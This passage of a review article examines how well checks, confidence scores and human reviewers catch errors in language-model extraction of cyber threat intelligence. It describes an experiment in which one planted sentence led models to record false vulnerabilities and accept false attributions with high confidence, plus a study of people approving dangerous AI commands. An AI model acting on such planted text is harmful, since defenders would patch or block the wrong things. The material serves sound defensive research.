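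Valletta and colleagues filled the system with labels for 5,303 sentences from 65 reports. They used six setups, pairing each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini) with each of two retrievers, the software that selects ATT&CK definitions for the prompt. **Every label had a complete link to a real sentence, but of all the labels that at least one setup proposed, only 25.3 per cent were correct according to the human annotations.**

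Even that figure comes from lenient scoring, because the researchers counted a label as correct if annotators had used it anywhere in the same report, including for a different sentence. However, the annotators may have missed some techniques, so some labels counted as wrong may be correct.

The links are still useful because they let a reviewer go straight to the sentence. If a model turns out to be unreliable, the team can also use the links to find every trusted label that depends on it and withdraw those with no other support. The researchers designed this withdrawal procedure but did not use it in their experiment.

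Requiring a supporting passage therefore catches fabricated claims when the model can't find any text for them. It catches background mentions and wrong technique labels only if a person or another model checks whether the passage supports the claim. An outdated fact passes either way, because the old bulletin does support version 4.2.

### Comparing a claim with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network, with links between related items. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *KGV*, use one to check claims against other reports. Their system, the Knowledge Graph-based Verifier, works as follows:

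1. It divides a collection of reliable reports into paragraphs, and links those that are adjacent, share keywords or have a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the highest.
2. A language model extracts the key points of the new report, mainly who attacked, how and when.
3. The model splits each point into single claims and reduces each claim to a triple, such as "APT28 – uses – phishing".
4. The system finds the part of the graph about the same group of attackers, and the model compares the claim with the facts there.

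Splitting the points matters because evidence for one part can make the whole point look true. In the researchers' example, a point about the group APT28 contains two claims, that it steals information through social engineering and that it does so through phishing. The graph confirms only the phishing claim, but a model that judges the point as a whole may accept both.

Phishing is a form of social engineering, so evidence of phishing supports the broader claim, although the researchers treat it as unsupported in this example. Evidence of social engineering doesn't support a claim of phishing, because an attacker could also deceive someone by telephone. A verifier needs a rule for broader and narrower terms, or it will reject true claims.

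Wu and colleagues tested the system on 864 questions from 200 reports, each accompanied by four reliable reports on the same group. F1 was 0.918 without the graph and 0.981 with it. An earlier version that didn't split the points or match triples made 112 errors, while the final version made 22.

This test is easier than daily work because the graph always contained four related reports, while a new group or an unfamiliar alias may have none. A language model wrote the false claims and people then checked and edited them, so these claims may differ from the errors in a real pipeline. The published comparison with rival methods also contains impossible values. For example, MUSER's F1 of 0.817 is higher than both its precision of 0.791 and its recall of 0.740, although F1 always lies between the two. The figures with and without the graph don't have this problem.

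A graph helps catch fabrications that contradict known facts, and outdated facts if it is newer than the report. To catch errors from background mentions, the graph must store the date and victim with each fact. The triple "The group – exploits – CVE-B" is true of the attacks in 2023, so without those details the graph would appear to confirm the false claim about the logistics break-in. The group's earlier behaviour is a useful hint when checking technique labels, but attackers change their methods.

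The pipeline also has to distinguish claims that contradict the graph from claims that aren't in it, which are common in the first report of a new attack.

### When a second model helps

A second model can check whether a passage supports a claim. It receives the claim, the passage and any relevant definition, and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence". Cheng and colleagues' system for technique labels includes a verification step of this kind. Such a verifier can catch background mentions and wrong labels, which depend on meaning, but it can also reject correct records.

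Using a second model to verify the first model's claims helps more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first model returns 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A verifier that wrongly accepts one in ten of those 20 leaves two errors. But if it shares the misunderstanding behind 15 of them, at least 15 errors remain in a record that a second model has approved.

The TRACE-CTI experiment tested a related method, in which models label the same text separately and the pipeline keeps only the labels they agree on. The researchers added the six setups one at a time and required all of them to agree.

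| Setups that had to agree | Setup added | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama | 38.0% |
| 2 | Mistral | 65.2% |
| 3 | Mistral with the other retriever | 69.6% |
| 4 | Llama with the other retriever | 75.3% |
| 5 | Phi-3.5 | 88.2% |
| 6 | Phi-3.5 with the other retriever | 90.6% |

Precision rose by 27.2 and 12.9 percentage points when a new model was added to the setups that had to agree, but by only 2.4 to 5.7 points when a model already included was added again with a different retriever. This suggests that a different model adds more information than a different retriever, but the order in which the setups were added may explain some of the pattern. The first agreement requirement would remove many errors whichever setups came first. Phi-3.5 also tended to use a narrower range of techniques, so requiring its agreement removes many labels, both right and wrong.

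The researchers also compared the labels from each pair of setups using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, so a higher value means less overlap. The distance averaged 0.32 for pairs with the same model and 0.43 for pairs with different models. The study included only one model from each family, although it presents this as a comparison of model families. It therefore doesn't show whether a larger Llama would be a useful check on a smaller one.

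The researchers ran each setup three times with randomness switched off and got identical outputs, so the repeat runs added nothing.

Requiring all six setups to agree also missed most of the correct techniques. It found only 16.3 per cent of them, while accepting a label from any setup found 88.2 per cent. For every 100 correct techniques in the reports, the strict rule would return about two wrong ones and the permissive rule roughly 260. The strict rule might suit a program that acts without supervision, but an analyst using it to look for gaps in detection would miss most of the attack.

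**Two setups can agree on a wrong label.** TRACE-CTI's trusted collection held 20,209 entries, with a separate entry for each setup and prompt that produced a label. Of these, 15,561 qualified because human annotators had assigned the same technique to the same report, a check that a live pipeline can't rely on for new reports. The other 4,648 qualified because at least two setups agreed on a technique that no annotator had assigned to the report. All six setups agreed in 126 of these. The annotators may have missed some techniques, but many of these labels are probably shared mistakes.

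Letting models discuss a case doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Meng and colleagues used several methods to sort failures into their 15 types and compared the results with those of human annotators. GPT-5's percentages for each type differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 points, and Gemini's by 1.6. A debate between four models, including these two, differed by 2.2 points, more than Gemini alone. The full method, in which people decided the uncertain cases, differed by 0.6 points.

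GPT-5, Gemini and the debate also shared a bias towards blaming memorised shortcuts. They attributed between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent of failures to these shortcuts, while people attributed 7.6 per cent. Adding another model with the same bias would not correct it. These figures, too, compare only totals, not judgements of individual failures.

A second model is most likely to add independent information if it comes from a different developer and doesn't see the first model's answer or reasoning. For CVE-B, the pipeline could give it the full report and ask, "What role did CVE-B play in the March break-in?" rather than "Is it correct that attackers exploited CVE-B?", which suggests an answer. A program can then compare the roles the two models assign to CVE-B. If the second model also has access to a newer bulletin, it can catch outdated facts that it couldn't detect from the original report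 alone.

Models are poor at checking their own output. In Qian's tests, DeepSeek approved most of its own wrong items. Two different models will also make the same mistake if the source report is false or a technique's definition is ambiguous. Only a better source or a clearer definition helps in those cases.

### Changing details that shouldn't matter

Meng and colleagues propose a counterfactual consistency check, which tests whether a model's answer depends on irrelevant details. A program makes several copies of the input and changes a different detail in each, such as the date, the victim's industry or the region. It does not change the evidence that should determine the answer, such as the attackers' tools and behaviour. The model then answers the question again for each copy.

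The consistency score is the share of copies that produce the original answer:

Ω(y|x) = (1/|K|) × Σ 1[argmax P(y′ | I_k(x)) = y]

Here x is the original input, y is the original answer, and I_k(x) is the copy of x with edit k. The argmax is the model's most probable answer to that copy. The bracket is 1 if that answer matches y and 0 otherwise, and |K| is the number of copies.

Suppose a model attributes the logistics break-in to a particular group because of the malware used. The program makes five altered copies. One moves the attack from March to June, and another changes the logistics company to a bank. The malware is the same in every copy, so the attribution should not change. If the model returns the same group for three copies and "unknown" for two, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the pipeline would flag the attribution.

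The method can also correct answers. It adds up the probabilities for each possible answer across the copies, gives less weight to copies on which the model was undecided, and chooses the answer with the highest total. The researchers measured how much this improved the results on each task.

| Task and measure | Model | Before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting false flags (F1) | Mixtral | 0.459 | 0.115 |
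| | GPT-5 | 0.679 | 0.088 |
| Linking vulnerabilities (accuracy) | GPT-5 | 0.652 | 0.042 |
| Recommending patches (F1) | GPT-5 | 0.702 | 0.038 |
| Extracting techniques (F1) | GPT-5 | 0.751 | 0.032 |
| Estimating the likelihood of exploitation (AUC) | GPT-5 | 0.821 | 0.015 |

AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen exploited vulnerability than to a randomly chosen unexploited one. The gain for this task was small. The largest gains in the table were in detecting false flags, which are clues attackers plant to incriminate somebody else. This makes sense because planted clues easily mislead a model that relies on superficial details. The gains apply to the corrected answers, so they don't show how many wrong records the score alone would flag.

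**The check gives misleading results when the edited detail affects the correct answer.** If the program swaps the dates on the vendor's two bulletins, version 4.2 becomes the newer fix for CVE-A, and a good model should change its answer. The check would flag this as a fault, and the correction could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dates also affect exploitation status and anything that will happen "within 30 days". The victim's sector matters when deciding how soon to patch, since CISA's deadlines bind federal agencies but not logistics companies.

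The pipeline therefore needs a list of permitted edits for each field. When checking attribution, the sector can be changed in most cases. When checking a fixed version, the victim's name can be changed but the date of a bulletin cannot. A subject expert should write this list, because a model that mistakes a relevant detail for an irrelevant one would probably make the same mistake when choosing the edits.

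A high score doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that labels every vulnerability "exploited in this incident" will score 1.0 on all of them. A reverse test can expose this by changing a detail that should alter the answer. For example, if the program replaces "against other companies in 2023" with "in the same break-in" and the role of CVE-B stays the same, the model probably ignored those words.

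The check can catch some background mentions and wrong labels that result from superficial associations, and some guesses from memory. It misses sentences that the model misreads in every copy, and it can't show that a bulletin is out of date. It is also the most expensive of the eight checks because every edit needs another model call. A team could reserve it for attributions and other judgements that would trigger an expensive response.

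### What each check catches

None of these studies ran all eight checks on the same records, so the comparison below is based partly on how the checks work. If a report describes an invented vulnerability, a record that accurately reflects the report can pass all eight checks, unless the graph or the second model has access to better sources than the report.

| Check | Added cost | Fabrication | Outdated fact | Background mention | Wrong technique label |
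|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Almost none | No | No | No | No |
| Closed list of labels | Almost none | Invented labels | Retired labels, if the list is current | No | No |
| Identifier lookup | A database query | Unassigned numbers, or numbers of other products | Rejected or revoked entries, new KEV listings | No | No |
| Exact comparison | A text search | Invented or altered values | No | No | No |
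| Supporting passage | A text search, plus a judgement of whether the passage fits | Claims without a passage | No | Only with the judgement | Only with the judgement |
| Knowledge graph | Maintaining the graph, plus model calls | Claims that contradict known facts | If the graph is newer than the report | If the graph stores dates and victims | Sometimes |
| Second model | At least one model call | Often | Only with a newer source | Often, unless both models misread the text | Often, unless both misunderstand the technique |
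| Irrelevant edits | One model call per edit | Some guesses from memory | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

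## Confidence scores and human review

A record can pass every automatic check and still wrongly list CVE-B as part of the March break-in, so people have to review some of the pipeline's output. They can't review all of it. GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 15 CVE numbers per report in Qian's tests. At that rate, 100 reports a day would produce 1,500 numbers, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need 25 hours to check them. Faster models lengthen the review queue. *CVE-LLM* (2025) describes a model that evaluates vulnerabilities 50 to 100 times as fast as an expert, so an expert would need 50 to 100 minutes to redo one minute of its work.

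A team with time to check only 300 of the 1,500 numbers has to choose which ones. A confidence score can help if right items tend to score higher than wrong ones, because reviewers can then concentrate on the low-scoring items. If the team also accepts every item scored above 95 per cent without review, the scores have to match how often the items are right, or the team will not know how many errors it is accepting.

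### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the items into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its items that are right. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, and N is the total number of items. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

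Suppose a model gives ten items a confidence of 90 per cent, and three of them are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.30 − 0.90| = 0.60. If the model also gives ten other items a confidence of 50 per cent and five of those are right, their gap is 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) for all 20 items is then (10/20 × 0.60) + (10/20 × 0) = 0.30.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for sorting. If 30 of 100 items are right and the model gives every item 30 per cent, the ECE is 0, but a reviewer can't tell which items to check first. A model that gives every right item 99 per cent and every wrong one 98 per cent sorts them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A team therefore has to test calibration and ranking separately.

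### Where a score can come from

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculate a probability for each one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a field gives the field a score. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a score of about 0.85. This score mainly reflects how predictable the text is, so a CVE number that appears five times in a report can score highly whatever its role in the incident. Many providers also withhold the probabilities. Of the three models that Mezzi and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o supplied them.

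Stated confidence is easier to obtain, because it only requires an instruction in the prompt to add a number from 0 to 100. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of its output, and the number may not match how often the model is right.

Self-consistency frequency requires repeated runs with some randomness. Qian used five runs per report section, which allows only six values from 0 to 1, so many items tie. Five runs cost more than one, although Qian describes the measure as free of extra cost.

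### Steady answers and inflated confidence

Mezzi and colleagues ran each extraction ten times with randomness set to zero and calculated the interval over which the overall scores varied. The interval was never wider than 0.02 when the models extracted information from a supplied report. It reached 0.06 when they answered questions from memory, where Gemini's recall for CVE numbers was between 0.19 and 0.25.

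The researchers treat this variation as a risk, since two runs could lead a team to patch different flaws. But in extraction, the constant error was much larger than the variation. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's precision for attack vectors stayed between 0.42 and 0.43, so in every run more than half of its answers were wrong. The intervals also describe averages over the whole collection, which don't change if one report gains an error and another loses one.

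The same study measured calibration using GPT-4o's token probabilities. The table gives the ECE for extraction.

| Item | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group responsible | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| CVE numbers | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4o better at extracting CVE numbers but made its confidence in them less reliable, so a team that improves its prompt has to measure calibration again. The low ECE figures for attack vectors are somewhat doubtful. Without examples, the study reports an ECE of 0.13 for attack vectors but a Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) of 0.46, which is too high to fit that ECE under the usual definitions.

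Stated confidence was less reliable in Qian's tests of newer models. Average confidence was between 80 and just over 90 per cent, but only 5 to 32 per cent of the items were right. For CVE numbers, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.84 to 0.94, and the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol showed the same pattern. Self-consistency frequency had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.21 on the same task.

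Some of this error comes from the narrow answer key. When Qian also counted other relevant items as correct, the error of the self-consistency frequency fell in five of six groups, in one case from 0.62 to 0.38, but stated confidence remained far too high.

To test ranking, Qian measured how many percentage points higher precision was among the 30 per cent of items with the highest scores than across the whole list.

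| Item | Model | Stated confidence | Self-consistency frequency | Number of mentions in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | DeepSeek | +4.2 | +17.9 | +36.7 |
| | GLM | +31.9 | +22.5 | +34.0 |
| CVE numbers | DeepSeek | +6.3 | +11.8 | +8.4 |
| | GLM | +10.9 | +13.1 | +8.2 |
| Entry techniques | DeepSeek | +6.6 | +15.3 | −3.4 |
| | GLM | +7.6 | +15.7 | −6.3 |

Only self-consistency frequency passed Qian's minimum of 10 points in all six rows. On the larger set of reports that Qian kept separate, its gains for CVE numbers were only 5.5 and 6.3 points, so the advantage is real but modest. Stated confidence was nearly useless for DeepSeek, which scored more than 97 per cent of its items between 80 and 100, but GLM's helped with groups.

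Counting mentions takes almost no compute and works very well for groups, presumably because a report repeatedly names the group it is about. It fails for techniques because models return catalogue names that may not appear in the report. Averaging an item's ranks by mention count and self-consistency gave the best or equal best result in five of the six rows.

A pipeline could also count how many models agree, but models tend to fail on the same cases. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and Deans (2025) had ChatGPT, Llama, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini rate the severity of more than 31,000 CVE entries. The models misjudged many of the same entries, and combining their answers improved the results only marginally. The descriptions often lacked the necessary context, which can't be supplied by adding another model that reads the same text.

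### What a review budget buys

Qian simulated reviewers who work down the list in order of self-consistency frequency and stop when their time runs out. For vulnerabilities, reviewing the first 20 per cent of items covered 96 per cent of the correct ones.

A reviewer would still have to read many wrong items. GLM returned roughly 1,400 CVE numbers from the 93 test reports, and about 97 of them matched the key. If the 96 per cent applies to GLM, a reviewer would read 280 numbers, confirm 93 and reject 187. The 96 per cent also covers only what the model extracted. GLM found 88 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the key, and 96 per cent of 88 per cent is about 85 per cent, so roughly one in seven would still be missing after the review, including some that GLM never extracted.

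The same method failed for groups of attackers. Of the first 13 items in the ranking, 11 were wrong, and reviewing from the top found fewer correct groups than picking at random until the review budget reached 30 per cent. This is probably because a well-known group that the report mentions for comparison appears in every run. When the ranking also used the number of mentions, 64 to 73 per cent of the highest-ranked groups were correct, compared with 27 to 32 per cent overall, but Qian still recommends that a person check each of them.

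Which items reviewers should check depends on what happens to the ones they skip. If the team discards unread items, it makes sense to start with those with the highest confidence scores, which include most of the correct vulnerabilities, and to sample a few with the lowest. If the pipeline uses the highest-scoring items automatically, reviewers also need to sample those, because an error with a perfect score will otherwise reach the firewall or the patch queue without review.

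These are simulations. They assume that a reviewer judges every item correctly, and they don't measure how long that takes.

### Resetting the thresholds

Qian also tried the scores on 30 reports from 2022 to 2025. Sorting by score still helped for every type of item and both models, but fixed cut-offs did not separate the items as they had on the older collection. For example, half of the CVE numbers with a frequency of 1.0 might be right in single-incident reports, while in a monthly bulletin that lists 60 flaws, all 60 might reach 1.0 although attackers have used only one.

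A simple adjustment that needs no correct answers is to set the cut-off by rank rather than by score, for example at the top 30 per cent of the new batch. For entry techniques, this brought the accuracy of each confidence band to within 9 points of its earlier value. Larger differences remained for groups and vulnerabilities, and Qian attributes these mostly to how difficult the reports were.

A cut-off by rank keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the error rate can still change. To measure it, people have to label a separate sample of the new material for each type of item. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If five of 50 sampled items are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 per cent.

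### One inserted sentence

In the harshest test, Qian added one sentence to each of 45 reports, written in the report's own style, and had the two cheap models extract the facts again.

| The inserted sentence | The model's response | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links a false vulnerability to the incident | Records it as part of the incident | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames a different organisation | Accepts the attribution | 73.3% | 95.6% |
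| Mentions a fake vulnerability and marks it as unrelated | Records it as part of the incident | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Retracts the real vulnerability | Drops it from the record | 34.1% | 76.2% |

DeepSeek's confidence scores averaged 98 per cent for the false vulnerabilities and GLM's about 86 per cent, much the same as for the true ones, so the scores did not help identify the false ones. The false vulnerabilities reappeared in 89 per cent of repeated runs.

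Qian concludes that reviewers can use confidence to choose what to check first, but not to establish what is true. The conclusion is sound, although the rows of the table support it in different ways. If somebody adds "The attackers also exploited CVE-D" to the invented report, a model that records CVE-D has read the text correctly, and an analyst with no other source would probably do the same. The near-total failure in the top row therefore doesn't show that the model read the text poorly. The model's confidence is about what the report contains, so checking whether the report is right requires another source.

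The sentence marked as unrelated tests whether a model reads correctly. DeepSeek failed this test in 12 of 45 reports, with an average stated confidence of 98 per cent and a frequency of 0.77. A model can therefore also state high confidence when it has plainly misread the text.

A faithful reader should drop a retracted vulnerability. Qian's answer key never changes, so GLM's 76.2 per cent counts as a failure, but a security team would want that response to a genuine correction. Repeated runs mostly still returned the retracted vulnerability, so a gate based on how often an answer recurs could let it back in.

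All of these sentences were artificial, and Qian did not run the test on GPT-6.1-Sol. A stronger model might do better on the unrelated mention, but it would have no better way of knowing that a well-placed lie is false.

A separate verification step has the same limit. Before sentences were inserted into the reports, GLM was a useful verifier. It judged 87 per cent of the correct items relevant to the incident, but only 50 per cent of the wrong items that the report mentioned. Ranking groups by this verdict and self-consistency raised precision at the top of the ranking by 41 points, the best result of any signal for groups. DeepSeek's verdicts hardly separated correct items from wrong ones. A third-party verifier called Jev cost five cents for 1,461 calls, but it helped only where its judgement of a short passage matched what counted as correct for the whole report. None of the verifiers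 remained reliable once the sentences were inserted. Qian suggests a quick trial before adding a verifier, to see whether it can tell known background mentions from correct items.

### Automatic use, review or hold

A gate can use two thresholds to divide records into three streams. In *When to Trust the Map*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for vulnerabilities in cars. Their system labels each CVE description with entries from the Automotive Threat Matrix, an industry catalogue similar to ATT&CK, with 14 tactics and 75 techniques.

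GPT-5.2 proposes tactics in five runs, then techniques for each tactic in five more. If a tactic appears in four of five runs and one of its techniques in three of five, their combined frequency is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In a separate call, the model extracts facts from the description, such as the affected component, and marks anything missing as unknown. It then scores how well those facts support each proposed label, whether they contradict it, and whether there is enough evidence to judge. This call doesn't include how often each label came up. A simple statistical model combines the signals into one probability, which the researchers calibrated on 62 vulnerabilities.

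Labels above the upper threshold go into use automatically, those below 0.10 go on hold, and a person reviews the rest. The researchers tried three upper thresholds on 58 recent vulnerabilities.

| Upper threshold | Used automatically | Sent to review | On hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 67 of 125 right (54%) | 6 of 53 right | 0 of 7 right |
| 0.38 | 60 of 83 right (72%) | 13 of 95 right | 0 of 7 right |
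| 0.74 | 43 of 49 right (88%) | 30 of 129 right | 0 of 7 right |

Even at the strictest setting, about one automatic label in eight was wrong, and the sample was so small that the true precision could be anywhere from 78 to 96 per cent. People would still have to review 70 per cent of the proposals. The system never proposed 25 of the 98 correct labels in the experts' answer key, so a perfect reviewer could confirm no more than 73 unless they also looked for labels that weren't in the queue.

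The combined probability had an ECE of 0.057, so a pipeline can be well calibrated when it trains and tests on the same kind of material. The evidence check contributed most to ranking correct labels above wrong ones. Heo and colleagues measured the chance that a correct label scores higher than a wrong one, which was 0.868 for the full system, 0.851 without the repeated runs and 0.705 without the evidence check. For this task, a team could skip the repeated runs and lose little ranking performance. However, the same model made and checked the proposals, and the check relies on the CVE description being true.

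The hold stream is the least tested part. Even if one in four held labels were right, a sample of seven would all be wrong about 13 per cent of the time. A hold also needs a stated trigger for review, such as a new bulletin or a set date, because a label that is held indefinitely is in effect deleted.

The order of the review queue should depend on importance as well as confidence, since a doubtful detail about unused software can wait. Cisco's threat intelligence team, which tracks attacks on language models, ranks incoming reports by importance. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's score, which runs from 0 to 5 and combines the priority of the attack technique and of the affected models, the credibility of the source and the ease of the attack. Reports above a threshold go to an analyst, and the rest are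 archived. Because an important report can still be false, a model only drafts the first assessment, and the analyst checks it against the original source.

### How well people catch errors

Sending doubtful records to human reviewers works only if the reviewers notice what is wrong. Heo and colleagues did not test whether analysts do, and the best measurements come from related tasks.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product on 167 outside security analysts, each of whom sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked alone, others saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a further group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it. The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono, who works for Microsoft, planted one wrong "malicious"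 verdict and one wrong "not malicious" verdict in every analyst's queue, each with a plausible reason. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about one in five "malicious" verdicts and one in twenty "not malicious" verdicts would be wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared a malicious email | 46% missed the attack | 17% missed it |
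| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | 54% also got it wrong | 48% got it wrong |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | 86% got it right | 65% got it right |
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | 88% got it right | 82% got it right |

The differences for flagged emails could be due to chance. For cleared emails, seeing the verdict made analysts more accurate when the agent was right but nearly three times as likely to miss an attack when it was wrong. Average time per email hardly changed, at 51 seconds with the agent and 57 without.

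Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it clears without showing them to anyone, because reviewers mostly agree with it. This practice produced most of the measured time savings, but it also removes the last chance to catch a missed attack. In a threat intelligence pipeline, the equivalent of a cleared email is a vulnerability that the model labels as background. If the model gives CVE-A the role "mentioned only", a reviewer who sees that label may well leave it unchanged.

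Tests on threat reports themselves have been smaller, but their results are more encouraging. Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, had six analysts label indicators by hand or with suggestions from their system LANCE. The suggestions cut the time per report by 43 per cent, and junior analysts made fewer errors. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports that combining models with expert feedback raised the precision of extracted indicators by 26 points. The model's output also included a detail the human analyst had overlooked, that attackers were exploiting a built-in administrator account with a blank password on many MikroTik devices.

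In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), the reviewers' corrections showed that technique labels and relationships were harder to check than names and other entities. The reviewers directly assessed only about 17 per cent of the dataset. A team with little time could use programs to verify most names and numbers, and have its reviewers check the links between them.

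Published time savings are a poor measure of review quality. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22 to 26 per cent faster with a language model, but it cautions that such figures mostly measure elapsed time and vary widely with the task. Its economic model also includes the time lost to errors found only at the end. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and six with a model. If one answer in five is wrong and the analyst has to redo the task by hand, the average rises to 6 + (0.2 × 10) = 8 minutes, and at two in five the saving is gone. An unnoticed error adds no time, so reviewers who miss errors appear more productive than those who catch them.

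Confident wording can make people more likely to accept a model's errors. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts classify emails or network traffic alone and with a model's help. In the email task, people were significantly more likely to follow the model when it phrased its answer definitively. Across both tasks, they corrected a wrong answer on the model's advice 28 times. They ignored correct advice more often (14 times) than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one (eight times). The participants weren't professional analysts, and the models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, are old.

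Professionals worry more about trust that grows with use. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in or with security operations centres. Almost all rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of language models, ahead of hallucination, and a few admitted that they didn't always check the output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and convincing explanations. One manager said that people who find the tool works eventually "skip the review, because it's easier". Most wanted models to raise too many alarms rather than too few and leave the final check to people, which would give staff who are already tired more to check. Some thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, although junior staff benefit most from its help. These are opinions, but Bono's results make the concern about missed attacks credible.

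### What a reviewer has to see

Showing the model's reasoning isn't enough to prevent over-reliance on its answers. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Several of the interviewed practitioners wanted reasons and sources so they could check the model's answers, while others pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer and that its citations aren't always reliable.

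For CVE-B, the review screen should therefore show the supporting passage in context, along with the publisher, the date and any conflicting source. LANCE highlights each indicator in the full report and puts the label and the reason next to it, so the analyst doesn't have to search for the passage. A summary is a poor substitute for the passage itself. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

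The reviewer also has to see what the model left out. If the screen shows only the items the model selected, the reviewer can notice that CVE-B doesn't belong but not that CVE-A is missing. If it instead lists every CVE number in the report with its assigned role, the reviewer may notice that CVE-A's role is wrong.

The same research found that asking people to decide before they see the model's answer also reduces over-reliance. The screen could ask the reviewer for the role of CVE-B before revealing the model's choice. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so a team might reserve it for records that would trigger an action with serious consequences. When it reveals the choice, the screen could show how often reviewers had confirmed similar items with the same score, for instance 9 of the last 50, instead of "98 per cent confident".

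### Why an approval proves little

If 97 of 100 records are right, the approval rate barely distinguishes a careful reviewer, who approves 97, from one who approves all 100 without reading them.

An experiment for the AI company Anthropic shows how often people can approve requests without properly checking them. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code used to ask users before running many commands, and they approved 97 per cent of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more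 requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Security analysts may well be more careful with a threat report than these testers were with a command. Still, the decline over a session is a warning for anyone who plans to send a reviewer hundreds of records a day. People may also review larger decisions more carefully, since users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of single commands.

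A pipeline can get better evidence of checking if it stores the reviewer's own answer instead of a tick:

```json
{
  "question": "What role did CVE-B play in the March break-in?",
  "reviewer_answer": "used by the same group elsewhere",
  "reviewer_evidence": "against other companies in 2023",
  "answered_before_seeing_model": true,
  "source_opened": true,
  "model_answer": "exploited in this incident"
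}
```

This entry shows that the reviewer found the words that settle the question and disagreed with the model. When the two agree, the entry is weaker evidence, because the reviewer could have copied the model's quotation. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a team has to mix known errors into the queue without announcing which records contain them, as Bono and Anthropic did.

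## How errors change defensive decisions, and which actions to automate

Once a record has passed its checks, a person or a program has to decide what to patch, block or disconnect. Some teams leave part of that decision to planning software, which works from facts and probabilities and has no access to the report they came from. A human reader would notice that an attack dates from 2023, but the date can be lost when a program converts the record into the planner's input.

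### From a record to an attack graph

An attack graph is a map of the ways into a network. Each node is something an attacker has achieved, such as access to a server, and each link is a step to another node. An attack path is a chain of links from the internet to the attacker's goal. Planning programs search for these paths, and defenders look for the cheapest measures that block them.

Many planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It gives each step preconditions, which must be true before the step, and effects, which are true afterwards. A simplified step for CVE-A could look like this:

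```lisp
(:action attacker-exploits-file-transfer-server
  :parameters (?s - server)
  :precondition (and (accepts-external-requests ?s)
                     (< (version ?s) 4.2))
  :effect (code-execution ?s))
```

One outdated value can hide an attack from the planner. Suppose version 4.2 didn't fix the vulnerability, so the vendor replaced it with 4.3. The step above doesn't apply to a server running 4.2, so the planner finds no path through that server, even though attackers can still get in.

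Experts have mostly written such files by hand. *CVE2AP*, from October 2026, has a language model write them from the short description in a CVE record. The prompt describes the usual stages of an attack, from an exposed system to the final damage, and limits the attacker's starting rights to those the description supports. The Metric-FF planner then checks whether the file is valid PDDL and whether any sequence of steps reaches the goal. If either check fails, the model receives the error message and can retry up to three times.

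The researchers tested six models on 21 vulnerabilities, each with 12 combinations of prompt and settings. GPT-5.5 did best, with these averages:

| Check | Share of files that passed |
|---|---|
| Valid PDDL | 86.9% |
| The planner finds a path to the goal | 78.6% |
| Another language model judges the path faithful | 93.1% |
| The path passes a text-similarity test | 53.8% |

The best of the models small enough to run locally, Qwen3-32B, wrote valid PDDL in only 39.7 per cent of cases.

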